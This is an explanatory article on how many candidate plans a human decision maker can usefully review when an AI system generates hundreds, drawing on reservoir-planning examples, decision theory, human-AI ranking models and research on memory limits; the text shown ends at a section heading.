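# How Many Options Can a Human Reviewer Usefully Compare?

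## From a pool of candidates to one decision

In many planning problems, a program now generates possible plans, simulates each one and reports how well it performs, and the person in charge reads the reports and picks one. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) surveys the tools for this kind of choice, with examples including building design, Finnish forestry and dams on the Nile. A single run can produce hundreds of options, but a person can study only a few carefully, so somebody has to decide how many to study and which ones.

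Researchers have put much more work into generating options than into choosing among them. Osika and colleagues found no standard procedure for choosing, and few systematic studies of who the decision makers are or what help they need. Much of the work relies on researchers' assumptions about decision makers.

### A reservoir with 200 policies

In a hypothetical case, a river authority runs one reservoir. Farms and a town downstream depend on its water, a turbine in the dam generates electricity, and the river below the dam floods in wet years. The authority asks an AI system for operating policies, which are rules for how much water to release each day given the lake level, the season and the forecast. The system returns 200. A simulation runs each policy through the same thirty years of weather and produces three scores: flood damage, the share of water demand met, and power output. An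 official must then choose one policy.

The goals conflict because a town needs a full reservoir to get through a drought, but a full reservoir has no room to absorb a flood. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes a dam problem of this sort, in which average inflow falls short of demand, so the operator has to fill the reservoir, which raises the risk of flooding upstream.

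The 200 policies are the candidate pool, and n is its size. The policies the official sees are the short list, and k is its length. The official is the reviewer, and each of the three measures is an objective.

The official is choosing among 200 rival policies, and adopting one rules out the others. This differs from approving proposed actions one at a time, as a manager does with expense claims or a programmer does when an AI agent asks permission before each command. An approver compares each proposal with a standard, or with doing nothing, and can approve them all. The number of requests per hour matters a lot there, but nobody has to decide how many to compare at once. That question arises only with rival options, which are the subject here. US law requires federal agencies to make such a comparison. Before a major action, an agency must report on the environmental impacts and, as the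 National Agricultural Law Center's *Reclamation Releases Final EIS for Colorado River* explains, consider more than one alternative to the action it prefers.

### Dominated options and the Pareto set

Here are made-up scores for four of the 200 policies.

| Policy | Flood damage ($ million a year) | Water demand met (%) | Power (GWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 88 | 310 |
| B | 9 | 97 | 330 |
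| C | 6 | 92 | 360 |
| D | 6 | 90 | 340 |

Policy D can go because it is a dominated option. Policy C causes no more flood damage than D, meets more of the demand and generates more power, so someone who cares only about these three things has no reason to prefer D.

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, put the definition in symbols. Write V_i(π) for the score of policy π on objective i, with the signs arranged so that more is always better (flood damage then counts as a negative number). Policy π dominates policy π′ when

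V_i(π) ≥ V_i(π′) for every objective i, and V_j(π) > V_j(π′) for at least one objective j.

The Pareto set consists of all the policies in the pool that no other policy in the pool dominates. For these four policies, the set is A, B and C.

This is a bit counterintuitive, because D comes last on no objective, while A comes last on two of the three. A stays because no other option results in less flooding.

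Suppose the official would pay $1 million for each extra percentage point of demand met and $1 million for each extra 10 GWh. After subtracting flood damage, the totals in millions of dollars are 122 for C, 121 for B, 118 for D and 115 for A. A colleague who counts each dollar of flood damage five times, because people live on the flood plain, gets 99 for A, 98 for C, 94 for D and 85 for B. The top option changes with the prices, but D trails C both times and would do so at any prices that reward more water and more power. An analyst can therefore rule out D without consulting the official, but must know what the official wants to choose among A, B and C.

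Some people first ask the official how much of one objective they would give up for another, then have the optimiser return a single policy. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (Ritter, Corzo and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual objection that preferences fixed in advance can keep the decision maker from ever seeing trade-offs that would have mattered. The official also may well have no answer. Osika and colleagues point to research on preference construction, which suggests that people often work out what they prefer as they choose. Asking only after the optimisation, however, leaves the official with a large set to choose from, since Pareto sets tend to grow with the number of objectives.

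### The stages in between

Seven steps lead from the AI system to the official's signature: generate, remove, group, pick representatives, show, compare, decide.

Generation starts from a model of the reservoir and a list of objectives, and ends with n policies and their scores. The value of n depends partly on how many policies the optimiser is set to carry at a time. Ritter and colleagues optimised five dams in Colombia's Nechí catchment for four objectives: average energy, firm energy (the monthly output that the plants exceed in 95% of months), flood hazard, and disturbance of the natural flow. They set the optimiser to carry 2,500 policies, partly to see the trade-offs in fine detail. After 175 hours and more than 300,000 simulations, it stopped with 2,500 policies, none of which dominated another. A setting of 500 would presumably have produced 500. Some pools are far smaller. *Adaptive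 (re)operations facilitate environmental flow maintenance downstream of multi-purpose reservoirs* (2024) reports 30 release strategies, 14 from one formulation of the problem and 16 from another.

Removal keeps only the Pareto set of the n policies. For the invented reservoir, suppose that leaves 80 of the 200. Which policies remain depends on their scores, which depend on the years of weather used in the simulation. Ritter and colleagues held back 2012 to 2015 for a test. When they ran all 2,500 policies through those years, most turned out to be dominated after all, and only 180 remained.

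Grouping sorts the 80 survivors into clusters of similar policies, say six. Grouping them by score can put policies that behave very differently in the same cluster, as Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) show in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*. They altered a standard test problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, spreading the treasures over the left and right sides of the map. Policies with similar scores then head in opposite directions, which would matter to the decision-maker if one side of the map were another country's territory. On the reservoir, two policies with the same average flood damage might differ in that one floods farmland every other spring and the other floods the town once in thirty years.

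The next step selects one representative policy from each of the six clusters. These six policies are the short list, so k = 6, and each stands for about a dozen survivors that the official will not see.

Showing means presenting the six policies in some order, in a table, a chart or a written summary. The display includes all six, but it may reduce thirty simulated years to three numbers for each policy. In the comparing step, the official uses the display to form their own judgement of the six. Computers and analysts do the work before this step, which is the first to take the official's time and attention. The official then chooses one policy or rejects all six, and a rejection sends the work back to an earlier step.

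Accounts of the method often go straight from removing candidates to choosing one. Reymond and colleagues describe a decision maker who uses the Pareto set to review all the available policies and then selects one. This is fine for A, B and C, but Ritter and colleagues leave the decision maker with 180 options, and it is hard to picture anyone reviewing that many properly.

Real decisions also follow these steps less neatly, as a recent one on the Colorado River did. The rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the river's two largest reservoirs, expire in 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency responsible for both, had to replace them. Slides from RiverWare (2023) describe how the agency's modellers coupled an evolutionary algorithm to its river model to produce and test thousands of policies. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* also let anyone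 design strategies and compare hundreds of them across more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, future demand and starting conditions. Users entered more than 500 strategies. The draft environmental study, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), analysed five alternatives.

Staff, rather than an algorithm, cut the 500 down to five. They drew on the strategies for ideas without treating them as formal input, and held over 100 meetings with states, tribes and other parties. They did not carry forward two rival proposals from the upper-basin and lower-basin states as full alternatives, because preliminary modelling showed that neither provided an adequate basis for running the two lakes together. However, they included parts of both in the alternatives they kept.

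The government chose none of the five alternatives. In July, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) added a sixth and named it as the preferred one. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) adopted it, as the department announced on 21 August in *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). The department says the sixth alternative lies within the range of the first five, but unlike them it is a ten-year framework under which officials will write new operating rules, normally every two years. The seven states had failed to agree on anything more definite. One stated purpose of the alternatives was to inform officials and the public about the trade-offs, and a short list can do that even if officials choose none of the options on it.

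### Four meanings of "usefully compare"

Whether six was the right number of policies to show the official depends on what counts as a good result. People who argue about how many options to show often have different results in mind.

One possible measure is the chance of picking the best option. Under this measure, a near miss counts as a failure. For the official who values C at 122, B at 121 and A at 115, picking B is just as wrong as picking A. The measure also requires a right answer, and A, B and C have one only after somebody has fixed the prices.

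A more forgiving measure is the value lost when the pick is not the best. The official loses 1 by picking B and 7 by picking A. The best policy may be missing from the short list, and the value lost for that reason is called regret. Value can also be lost because the policy was on the list but the official misjudged it. An analyst who does not know the official's preferences can still ask how large the loss would be on average or at worst, and the two figures can differ greatly. Reymond and colleagues call the worst-case figure highly pessimistic because a set that reproduces almost the whole range of trade-offs still scores badly if it misses one point.

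Researchers can measure the time and effort a comparison takes separately from the quality of the choice. Osika and colleagues describe an experiment by Dy and colleagues (2022) that recorded both time and accuracy while varying the number of options and dimensions in a chart.

The last measure is whether the reviewer is satisfied with the choice, or willing to choose at all. Psychological research on choice overload often examines this, along with whether people make poorer choices. Satisfaction doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of the choice. A reviewer might feel at ease with a short list of two poor options, and uneasy after picking the best of thirty.

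To see how far the measures can diverge, suppose an assistant draws the short list at random from the 200 policies. Suppose also that the policies are evenly spaced in value from worst to best, that each takes ten minutes to study, and that the official never misjudges one.

| | k = 10 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best policy is on the list | 5% | 20% |
| Average value lost, as a share of the gap between worst and best | about 9% | about 2% |
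| Time to study the list | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

An official who reviews ten policies has a very poor chance of picking the best one, and the chance is still poor with forty. But ten already does well when measured by value lost. Reviewing the other thirty recovers about 7% of the gap and takes five more hours. The table doesn't show whether the official would be happier with ten or forty, or would give up partway through the forty and choose nothing.

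Which of these should count most depends on the decision. The Colorado basin supplies about 40 million people, and the new rules there will affect them for a decade, so it is worth spending some extra weeks of study to avoid a poor choice. New operations also had to begin on 1 October 2026, so declining to choose was not an option. For an operator who has to set tonight's release before a storm arrives, time may matter more than the last few per cent of value.

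## What one more option adds and what it costs: the theory

Real reviewers sometimes misjudge policies, unlike the official in the earlier example who received a random short list. Adding a policy to the list raises the chance that the list contains a very good one. But if the reviewer's time is limited, it also leaves less time for each of the other policies, so the judgements get worse. A few simple models show where the gain stops being worth the loss, and their results are quite different depending on whether the list is drawn at random from the pool or selected by an AI system.

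### A random draw from the pool

Suppose the official could put a true value on each of the 200 policies, and that these values follow a bell curve. We measure value in standard deviations from the average policy, so the values have mean 0 and variance 1. For the reservoir, let one standard deviation be worth $5 million a year.

e_k is the average value of the best of k policies drawn at random. It is 0 for one policy, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.87 for twenty. The returns diminish quickly. The second policy adds 0.56, or $2.8 million a year, while the twenty-first adds about 0.02, or $0.1 million.

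But even $0.1 million a year would pay for a lot of staff time. An official who could spend as long as necessary on each policy, and judge it correctly, should probably consider well over twenty. The obvious reason to keep the list shorter is a deadline.

### Splitting a fixed amount of time

Suppose the official splits one working day evenly among k policies. Their estimate of each policy's value is the true value plus a random error, called judgement noise. If halving the study time doubles the variance of this noise, as it does when someone averages repeated measurements, then the noise on each policy has variance c × k, where c is the variance when the official spends the whole day on one policy.

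The average value of the policy the official picks follows in three steps.

1. The estimates vary more than the true values do, because they include the noise. Their variance is 1 + ck, so the highest of k estimates averages e_k × √(1 + ck).
2. Only part of a high estimate is real. Of the total variance 1 + ck, the true values account for 1, so a policy with estimate x has an average true value of x / (1 + ck).
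3. Dividing the highest estimate by 1 + ck gives the average true value of the pick: **e_k / √(1 + ck)**.

The numerator and denominator both grow with k. Here are some values for a careful official (c = 0.1), a hurried one (c = 0.5) and one who can barely tell the policies apart (c = 10).

| Policies on the list (k) | Best policy on the list (e_k) | Value of the pick, c = 0.1 | Value of the pick, c = 0.5 | Value of the pick, c = 10 |
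|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.515 | 0.399 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.870 | 0.594 | 0.161 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.950 | 0.622 | **0.163** |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.037 | **0.637** | 0.160 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.088 | 0.628 | 0.153 |
| 13 | 1.67 | **1.100** | 0.609 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.078 | 0.563 | 0.132 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.966 | 0.472 | 0.108 |

The best k is 13 for the careful official, 7 for the hurried one and 5 for the one who can barely tell the policies apart. These numbers are illustrations, and c would be hard to measure for a real official. The noise becomes as large as the real differences at 1/c policies, which is ten for the careful official and two for the hurried one.

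The peaks are also very flat. With any list of 9 to 20 policies, the careful official loses at most about 2% of the value available at 13, so the choice between 12 and 14 matters little. The loss is greater when the list is very short than when it is long, at 21% with four policies compared with 12% with forty.

The formula doesn't include the size of the pool, so if the short list is a random draw, an official with a day to spend should look at 13 policies whether the optimiser produced 200 or 20,000.

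In the bell-curve case, the best number is five for any c above about 3, so the 5 in the last column does not depend on choosing c = 10. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote, 2022) derives the same formula for bell-shaped values, with "capacity" in place of 1/c. It reports that five is the best number when capacity is small (large c), for other distributions of value as well.

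Five is the best number when the official learns almost nothing from a day's study, and it is then only slightly better than four: five policies yield 0.163 and four yield 0.161. That official would gain far more from extra time or better information than from a list of the right length. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote found that when capacity is large, the best number rises with capacity, but more slowly. Cutting c from 0.1 to 0.01, a tenfold increase in capacity, raises the best number from 13 to roughly 50.

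They also found that splitting the time evenly works better than splitting it unevenly. This result assumes that the official fixes the timetable before opening the first file, an assumption many reviewers would reject. In practice, an official who sees after five minutes that a policy floods the town will put it aside and spend the remaining time on other policies. This makes a long list less of a drawback than the table suggests.

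The table leaves out the time the official needs to open each policy's file, read the rules and work out what the charts mean before judging it. Suppose this takes 24 minutes of an eight-hour day for each policy, and only the remaining time improves the estimates. The noise variance becomes ck / (1 − 0.05k), and the careful official's best list shrinks from 13 policies to 7. The value of the pick from the best list falls from 1.10 to 0.94. With twenty policies, the official would spend the whole day reading and have no time left to compare them. A clearer summary cuts the reading time, so it can justify a longer list.

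### Why the winner disappoints

The same three steps show that the official overestimates the chosen policy on average. With c = 0.1 and 13 policies, the highest estimate averages 2.53, but the true value of the policy behind it averages 1.10. In money, the official expects a policy $12.6 million a year better than average and gets one $5.5 million better.

This is the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that it affects anyone who takes uncertain estimates at face value and chooses the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to reflect a favourable error as well as a good policy, so it is likely to be too high.

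In the model, the gap between the estimate and the truth is

e_k × ck / √(1 + ck).

For the careful official, the gap is 0.10 with two policies, 0.35 with four, 1.43 with thirteen and 2.16 with twenty. It grows because a longer list offers more chances for a large lucky error, and because less time per policy makes the errors larger. The gap would grow even if the noise stayed the same. Smith and Winkler take three options that are all worth exactly zero and add noise with a standard deviation of one to each estimate. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it would average 2.04.

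The gap shrinks when the options differ in true value, though less quickly than the original paper reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the paper's numbers, which were wrong because of a simulation error. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation of noise apart, the gap is 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05, and the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time.

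Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates before using them. In the model this means dividing each one by 1 + ck, as in the second step above, so the careful official with 13 policies would cut every estimate by more than half. If all the estimates are equally noisy, their order doesn't change and the official picks the same policy. Shrinking can still affect the decision if the official might reject the whole list, since a policy that looks much better than the current rules may not be better at all. It can also change which policy ranks first when some estimates are noisier than others. A policy that relies on an untried forecasting method could top the list mainly because nobody knows how it would perform, and shrinking would cut its estimate more than the others.

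The curse can arise before the official sees any policies. An optimiser keeps the policies with the best simulated scores, which are themselves estimates, so it tends to favour those that suited the particular years of weather in the simulation. This probably helps explain why so few of the Nechí policies passed Ritter and colleagues' test on held-back years.

### Many options briefly, or a few in depth

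So far the official could divide the day into periods of any length. But some evidence comes in whole units, such as test runs, site visits or interviews. *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) studies this version of the problem.

Suppose the reservoir official can order a fixed number of test runs. Each run tests one policy against one year of weather, and the policy passes or fails. Each policy has its own unknown pass rate, and before testing, every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The official orders all the runs at once, sees the results and adopts the policy that looks best. They can test many policies once each (breadth) or a few many times (depth).

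Moreno-Bote and colleagues give a formula for the expected pass rate of the policy adopted, which produces these figures.

| Test runs available | Policies tested × runs each | Expected pass rate of the policy adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 × 1 | **65%** |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 61% |
| 10 | 10 × 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 × 2 | **72%** |
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 64% |
| 100 | 100 × 1 | 67% |
| 100 | 20 × 5 | 85% |
| 100 | 10 × 10 | **87%** |
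| 100 | 5 × 20 | 82% |

With four runs, it's best to test four policies once each. With a hundred runs, testing a hundred policies once each is a bad plan, because the result is barely better than with four runs. About half the policies would pass, and the official would have no way to tell them apart. A policy that passes its only test has an expected pass rate of two-thirds, no matter how many others failed.

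Moreno-Bote and colleagues found that below a threshold of somewhere between four and ten runs, the best plan is to test as many policies as possible. Above that threshold, the best plan changes abruptly, and the best number of policies grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. This is consistent with the result that a reviewer with very little capacity should examine five options, because capacity is in different units in the two results. An official can divide ten minutes among five policies, but can't divide two test runs that way.

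*Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (Vidal, Soto-Faraco and colleagues, 2022) used a game about buying apricots to test whether people behave like this. Players saw 10 or 32 suppliers and got between 2 and 32 coins, each of which bought one apricot from a supplier of their choice. They found out which apricots were good only after spending every coin. They then bought 100 apricots from one of the suppliers they had tried. The researchers ran four versions, with 18 or 45 players in each, and varied the average share of good apricots from 25% to 75%.

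Players with two or three coins tried almost as many suppliers as they had coins, while those with the most coins tried only about 0.4 suppliers per coin. The number of suppliers they tried grew with the number of coins raised to a power of about 3/4. The optimal power over the range tested was 0.88 when good apricots were rare, 0.73 when half were good and 0.61 when most were. The players' powers were 0.80, 0.71 and 0.69, so they adjusted in the right direction but not by enough. They also moved gradually from breadth to depth, whereas the switch is sudden in the theory. They spread their coins too evenly among the suppliers they tried, which worsened their results only slightly.

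This is fairly encouraging about people's instincts, but the game was much simpler than choosing a reservoir policy. Every coin bought the same amount of information, and a good apricot was good for everyone. The official has to work out both what each policy does and how much its effects matter.

### When an AI system has ranked the pool

A random short list usually leaves out the best policies in a large pool. The best of 200 policies has an average value of 2.75, and the best of 13 drawn at random has 1.67, so the careful official's regret is 1.08. Misjudging the 13 adds a further loss of 0.57. More study can reduce only this second loss. Reducing the regret requires putting better policies on the list, which an AI system that can rank the pool might do.

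Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, model an algorithm that ranks n items and shows its top k to a person, who picks one. Both make random errors, and the goal is to maximise the chance of picking the best item. With k = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and with k = n the person does.

They describe the errors with the Mallows model, a standard way to generate imperfect rankings. For example, suppose the true order of the three undominated policies from the reservoir is C, B, A. A ranking's error, d, is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. The probability of each ranking is proportional to exp(−φ × d), where φ is the accuracy parameter. At φ = 0 all rankings are equally likely, and as φ grows the probability of the correct one approaches 1. At φ = 1 the probabilities are as follows.

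| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order (d) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0 | 48.6% |
| C, A, B | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 1 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6.6% |
| A, C, B | 2 | 6.6% |
| A, B, C | 3 | 2.4% |

C comes first in the top two rows, so an AI system or an official with this accuracy finds the best policy 66.5% of the time when working alone.

If the AI system shows its top two options instead, it shows C and B 66.5% of the time and C and A 24.5% of the time. In the remaining 9% it leaves C out, so the official can't choose it. The official prefers C to B with probability 73.1%, and C to A with probability 84.4%. Together they find C with probability 0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844, which is 69.3%.

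The gain is small because the official correctly picks C from second place in 18.6% of cases but rejects a correct first choice in 15.9%. Donahue and colleagues prove that with equal accuracy, independent errors and k = 2, correct changes are always more likely than mistaken ones, however many items there are.

The proof pairs each rescue with a loss. In a rescue, the AI system ranks B first and C second, and the official picks C. Swapping B and C in both rankings gives the paired loss, where the AI system ranks C first and the official picks B. The swap corrects exactly one pair in the AI system's ranking, making that ranking more likely by a factor of e^φ. It also adds at least one wrong pair to the official's ranking, making that ranking less likely by at least the same factor. Every rescue is therefore at least as likely as its paired loss, and some are more likely. This argument fails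 on a longer list, because C might start in third place or lower, where the swap can correct several pairs at once.

The theorem establishes that showing two policies beats showing one, but not that two is the best number. Two does seem to be best in small cases. For example, with a fourth policy at the bottom of the true order and φ still at 1, either party alone finds C 64.4% of the time. Showing two policies raises this to 68.3%, while showing three raises it only to 66.4%.

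### Who needs to be more accurate

The theorem assumes that the official and the AI system are equally good. If they aren't, the benefit of combining them depends on which one is better. Suppose one has φ = 1 and finds C 66.5% of the time alone, while the other has φ = 0.8 and finds it 60.6% of the time. If the official is the better judge, the two together reach 67.2%, so the official gains from a less accurate assistant. If the AI system is the better judge, they reach only 65.3% together, and the official would do better to accept the AI system's first choice.

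This is because the AI system has the easier task. It only has to get C into the top two, and once it does this nearly every time, further accuracy helps little. The official makes the final choice, so their errors directly affect the outcome.

For n = 3 and k = 2, Donahue and colleagues work out how much the official and the AI system can differ in accuracy with the official still gaining. A more accurate official gains if the AI system's φ is no more than 0.3 lower and the official's φ is no more than 1.3 times as large. When the AI system is more accurate, they prove a gain only within a margin of about 1%, for officials with φ up to 1. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a human choosing from a short list will improve on a very capable AI system, because on a question with one right answer, the human must be about as good a judge as the system, or better.

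But the reservoir problem has no right answer until somebody sets the prices. The official may know things about those prices that the AI system doesn't, and this model would count that knowledge as accuracy. The case for involving the official is much stronger for setting prices than for predicting floods.

### Anchoring

The gain also depends on the official making their own mistakes. If they see the AI system's ranking first, it may pull their judgement towards it. This is anchoring, and Donahue and colleagues build it into the Mallows model with a weight w between 0 and 1. The distance that determines how likely the official is to produce a ranking becomes

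(1 − w) × (distance from the true order) + w × (distance from the AI system's order).

At w = 0 the official's errors are independent of the AI system's. At w = 1 the official treats the AI system's order as the truth, and reproduces it with random errors. For the three policies, with φ = 1 and two shown, the results are:

| Anchoring weight (w) | Chance that the official picks C |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
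| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 55.2% |

The AI system alone scores 66.5%, so in this example a weight of a quarter is enough to eliminate the benefit. Donahue and colleagues prove that at w = 1 the pair does worse than the AI system alone, because a fully anchored official adds errors in copying but no knowledge of their own. This holds for any list shorter than the full pool, however accurate either party is.

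For weights in between, they simulated five items and found that the pair can still do better if the weight is small or the list is short. With strong anchoring, the best length can fall to one. This argument for a short list differs from the one about time, because the official might have all week and still do worse with five policies than with two.

Shared information can have a similar effect without any psychological influence. If the AI system and the official rely on the same flood simulation, and it underestimates damage in the town, they will tend to make the same mistake. An official who reads only the three scores that the AI system used may make few errors independent of the system's, but may also add little independent knowledge. A second source, such as an engineer who remembers the last flood, could help more than adding another policy to the list.

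### A curator that makes different mistakes

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) show in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* that an AI system that disagrees with the official can sometimes help even more than one that only makes independent mistakes. They call the algorithm a curator because it narrows the options and leaves the choice to a person, and they call it misaligned if its underlying order of preference differs from that person's.

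In their example, a driver named Alice chooses among three routes. She truly prefers route 1, then route 2, then route 3. One time in ten she mixes up routes 1 and 2, so on her own she picks the best route 90% of the time. A perfectly aligned map app that showed two routes would show 1 and 2, the pair she confuses, and she would still be right 90% of the time. An app that wrongly ranked route 3 above route 2 would show 1 and 3. Alice never confuses those, so she would pick the best route every time.

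The app helps by getting route 2 wrong, because this removes the option Alice might mistake for the best. Song and colleagues prove that if only the best item has value, the ideal curator puts that item first and ranks the others in reverse order. The worst curator puts it last and keeps the others in their correct order. For the three policies at φ = 1, an AI system that aims for the order C, A, B raises the chance of finding C from 69.3% to 74.0%.

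This requires the curator to agree with the person about the top item, because a mistake there always hurts. Song and colleagues find that misplacing two other items tends to help when some item is far more valuable than both, the person is reasonably accurate, and the two items are far apart in the person's ranking. It hurts when the person's judgement is very noisy or the misplaced items are nearly as good as the best.

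The reservoir example fails the last test. The official has an 84% chance of picking C when the list is C and A, and a 73% chance when it is C and B. But by the official's own valuation, picking B instead of C loses $1 million, and picking A instead of C loses $7 million. The average loss is therefore about $0.3 million with B on the list and $1.1 million with A. An official who measures success by value lost should prefer the aligned list, C and B, unless they would mistake A for C less than about 4% of the time. The Mallows model uses only positions in the ranking and ignores how far apart the values are, so with a gap as large as $7 million the official might well be that reliable.

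The problem is harder when one AI system serves many reviewers. Song and colleagues show that the system with the highest total benefit always produces the same list. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, that list can leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen unaided. Adding some randomness can fix this in certain cases, because an unusual option that appears now and then helps the few people who want it, and everyone else can usually recognise it and pass over it.

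In the extreme case of disagreement, the two parties' tastes are unrelated. Khovanova and Klain (2023), in *What's for dessert?*, consider two people sharing one dessert from a menu of N. One lists their top K, and the other picks from that list. On average, the chosen dessert ranks (N + 1)/(K + 1) in the picker's preferences and (K + 1)/2 in the list-maker's, where 1 is the favorite. A longer list therefore helps the picker and hurts the list-maker. The sum of the two average ranks is smallest at K = √(2N + 2) − 1, where both people do equally well.

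For 200 policies this comes to 19, and each side gets roughly its tenth choice. This length grows with the pool, unlike the best length for a random draw. If a power company made the list and an official representing the farms chose from it, a list of six would give the company its third or fourth choice on average and the farms their twenty-ninth. So the company would have a reason to keep the list short even if it didn't steer the official towards any particular policy.

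## How people compare several options: memory, attention and shortcuts

The models so far treat the official's judgement of a policy as its true value plus noise, with less noise when there is more time for each policy. They leave out how a person compares policies. Psychologists have studied the limits on this kind of thinking since the 1950s. One early result, that the mind can handle seven things, plus or minus two, came from experiments that didn't involve choosing among options, though people who write about short lists often quote it.

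### What Miller measured

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed two main kinds of experiment. In the first, listeners heard one tone at a time and identified each by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. Miller expressed the limit in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely answers. However many tones there were, the listeners' answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart. In similar tests, people could tell apart about five levels of loudness, four levels of saltiness and at least ten positions of a pointer on a line. The average over all the senses tested was 6.5.

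The reservoir official would be in this position only if an analyst showed the flood damage of one policy at a time, as an unlabelled bar, and asked which policy it belonged to. In practice the official sees the bars side by side and only has to say which is shorter. This is a relative judgement, which Miller lists first among ways around the limit. Another way is to use things that differ in several respects. Listeners who rated tones on six features at once could tell about 150 of them apart, although adding features made them less accurate on each one. Similarly, an official who takes in more objectives at a glance may get a rougher idea of each.

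The second kind of experiment tested memory. People heard a list and could repeat back about nine binary digits, eight decimal digits or five words. Miller concluded that this limit depends on the number of units, which he called chunks, and hardly at all on how much information each one carries. People can therefore remember more by making the units bigger. The psychologist Sidney Smith practiced translating groups of binary digits into single numbers until he could repeat back about 40 binary digits.

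Miller warned against treating the two limits as one. He suspected that the recurrence of seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

### Four chunks

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) argued that seven is too high even for memory. When experimenters stop people from grouping or rehearsing the items, most people retain three to five, with an average of about four. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives the same range for young adults.

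Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve chunks to someone who has never seen them before, and four to someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS. Similarly, a new official might need to remember separately that a policy keeps the lake low in spring, refills it in June, and cuts the farms' water before the town's. An engineer who has run the dam for twenty years may recognise a familiar type of policy and remember it as one chunk. The number of policies a person can keep in mind therefore depends partly on their experience.

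Cowan's estimate excludes tasks in which the items stay visible, as they do in a short list on the desk, because people can look again to check anything they have forgotten. The limit of four applies to what the official must remember while looking from one row to the next, perhaps three scores for policy C and the fact that C is the current favourite, rather than to the length of the list. An official could get through all 200 policies with no more than two in mind at once by comparing a pair, keeping the better one and comparing it with the next. This would be slow, and the official might discard the best policy by mistake.

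### Variables that depend on one another

Some problems don't split into small steps like this. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others. For example, if releasing water early reduces flooding only when the forecast is wet, that is a two-way interaction. If this is true only when the lake is already high, it is a three-way interaction. People have to consider all the variables together to understand such a pattern. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

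This limit concerns variables, not options, but it could still affect the official, depending on how the objectives combine. With the fixed prices used earlier, the official can value water, power and flood damage separately and add up the results, so each step is about as hard with ten objectives as with three. But extra power may be worth less in a year when the town is short of water, and the harm from a shortage may depend on whether a flood has just damaged the crops. The official then can't set one price without considering the others, and four or five objectives that interact like this may be too many to handle without a written model.

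Halford warned in a University of Queensland statement (2005) that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving some aspects out. That could be more dangerous than giving up, because the worker still produces an answer.

### How seven became a rule for short lists

Some optimisation researchers cite Miller to justify a small number of solutions. In *Solution Subset Selection for Final Decision Making in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization*, Ishibuchi, Pang and Shang (2020) address the problem of large Pareto sets, one of which had 220,298 solutions. They describe Miller's number as a biological limit on how much information people can handle at once, and conclude that a program must select a small subset. However, their method does not use the number seven. The decision maker sets the size of the subset, and they give 10 as an example.

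The same researchers are more cautious in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization Algorithm Framework with Three Solution Sets* (2020), writing only that people's reluctance to examine many solutions may be related to Miller's number. They suggest 5 to 10 solutions for someone who will examine each one by hand, and up to a million for someone who wants to see the shape of the whole Pareto set on a graph.

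The rule has spread to nearby fields. *The quality of priority ratios estimation in relation to a selected prioritization* (2017), a paper on methods that rank options by comparing them in pairs, cites Miller for the claim that people can't deal accurately with more than about seven things at a time. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) cite him for a limit of "around 7 options" when they recommend that AI design tools show fewer designs at once. They also mention the evidence for a limit of four.

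A similar number can come from geometry. According to *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), five to seven solutions may be enough to represent the trade-off between two objectives, and the number needed grows exponentially as objectives are added. If two objectives needed five solutions and each additional objective multiplied that number by five, three objectives would need 25 and four would need 125. A person's memory capacity does not increase with the number of solutions needed to cover the trade-offs.

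Seven may still be a sensible length for some lists. In the bell-curve example, the hurried official did best with seven options and the careful official with 13, because the hurried official's estimates were noisier.

### Options times objectives

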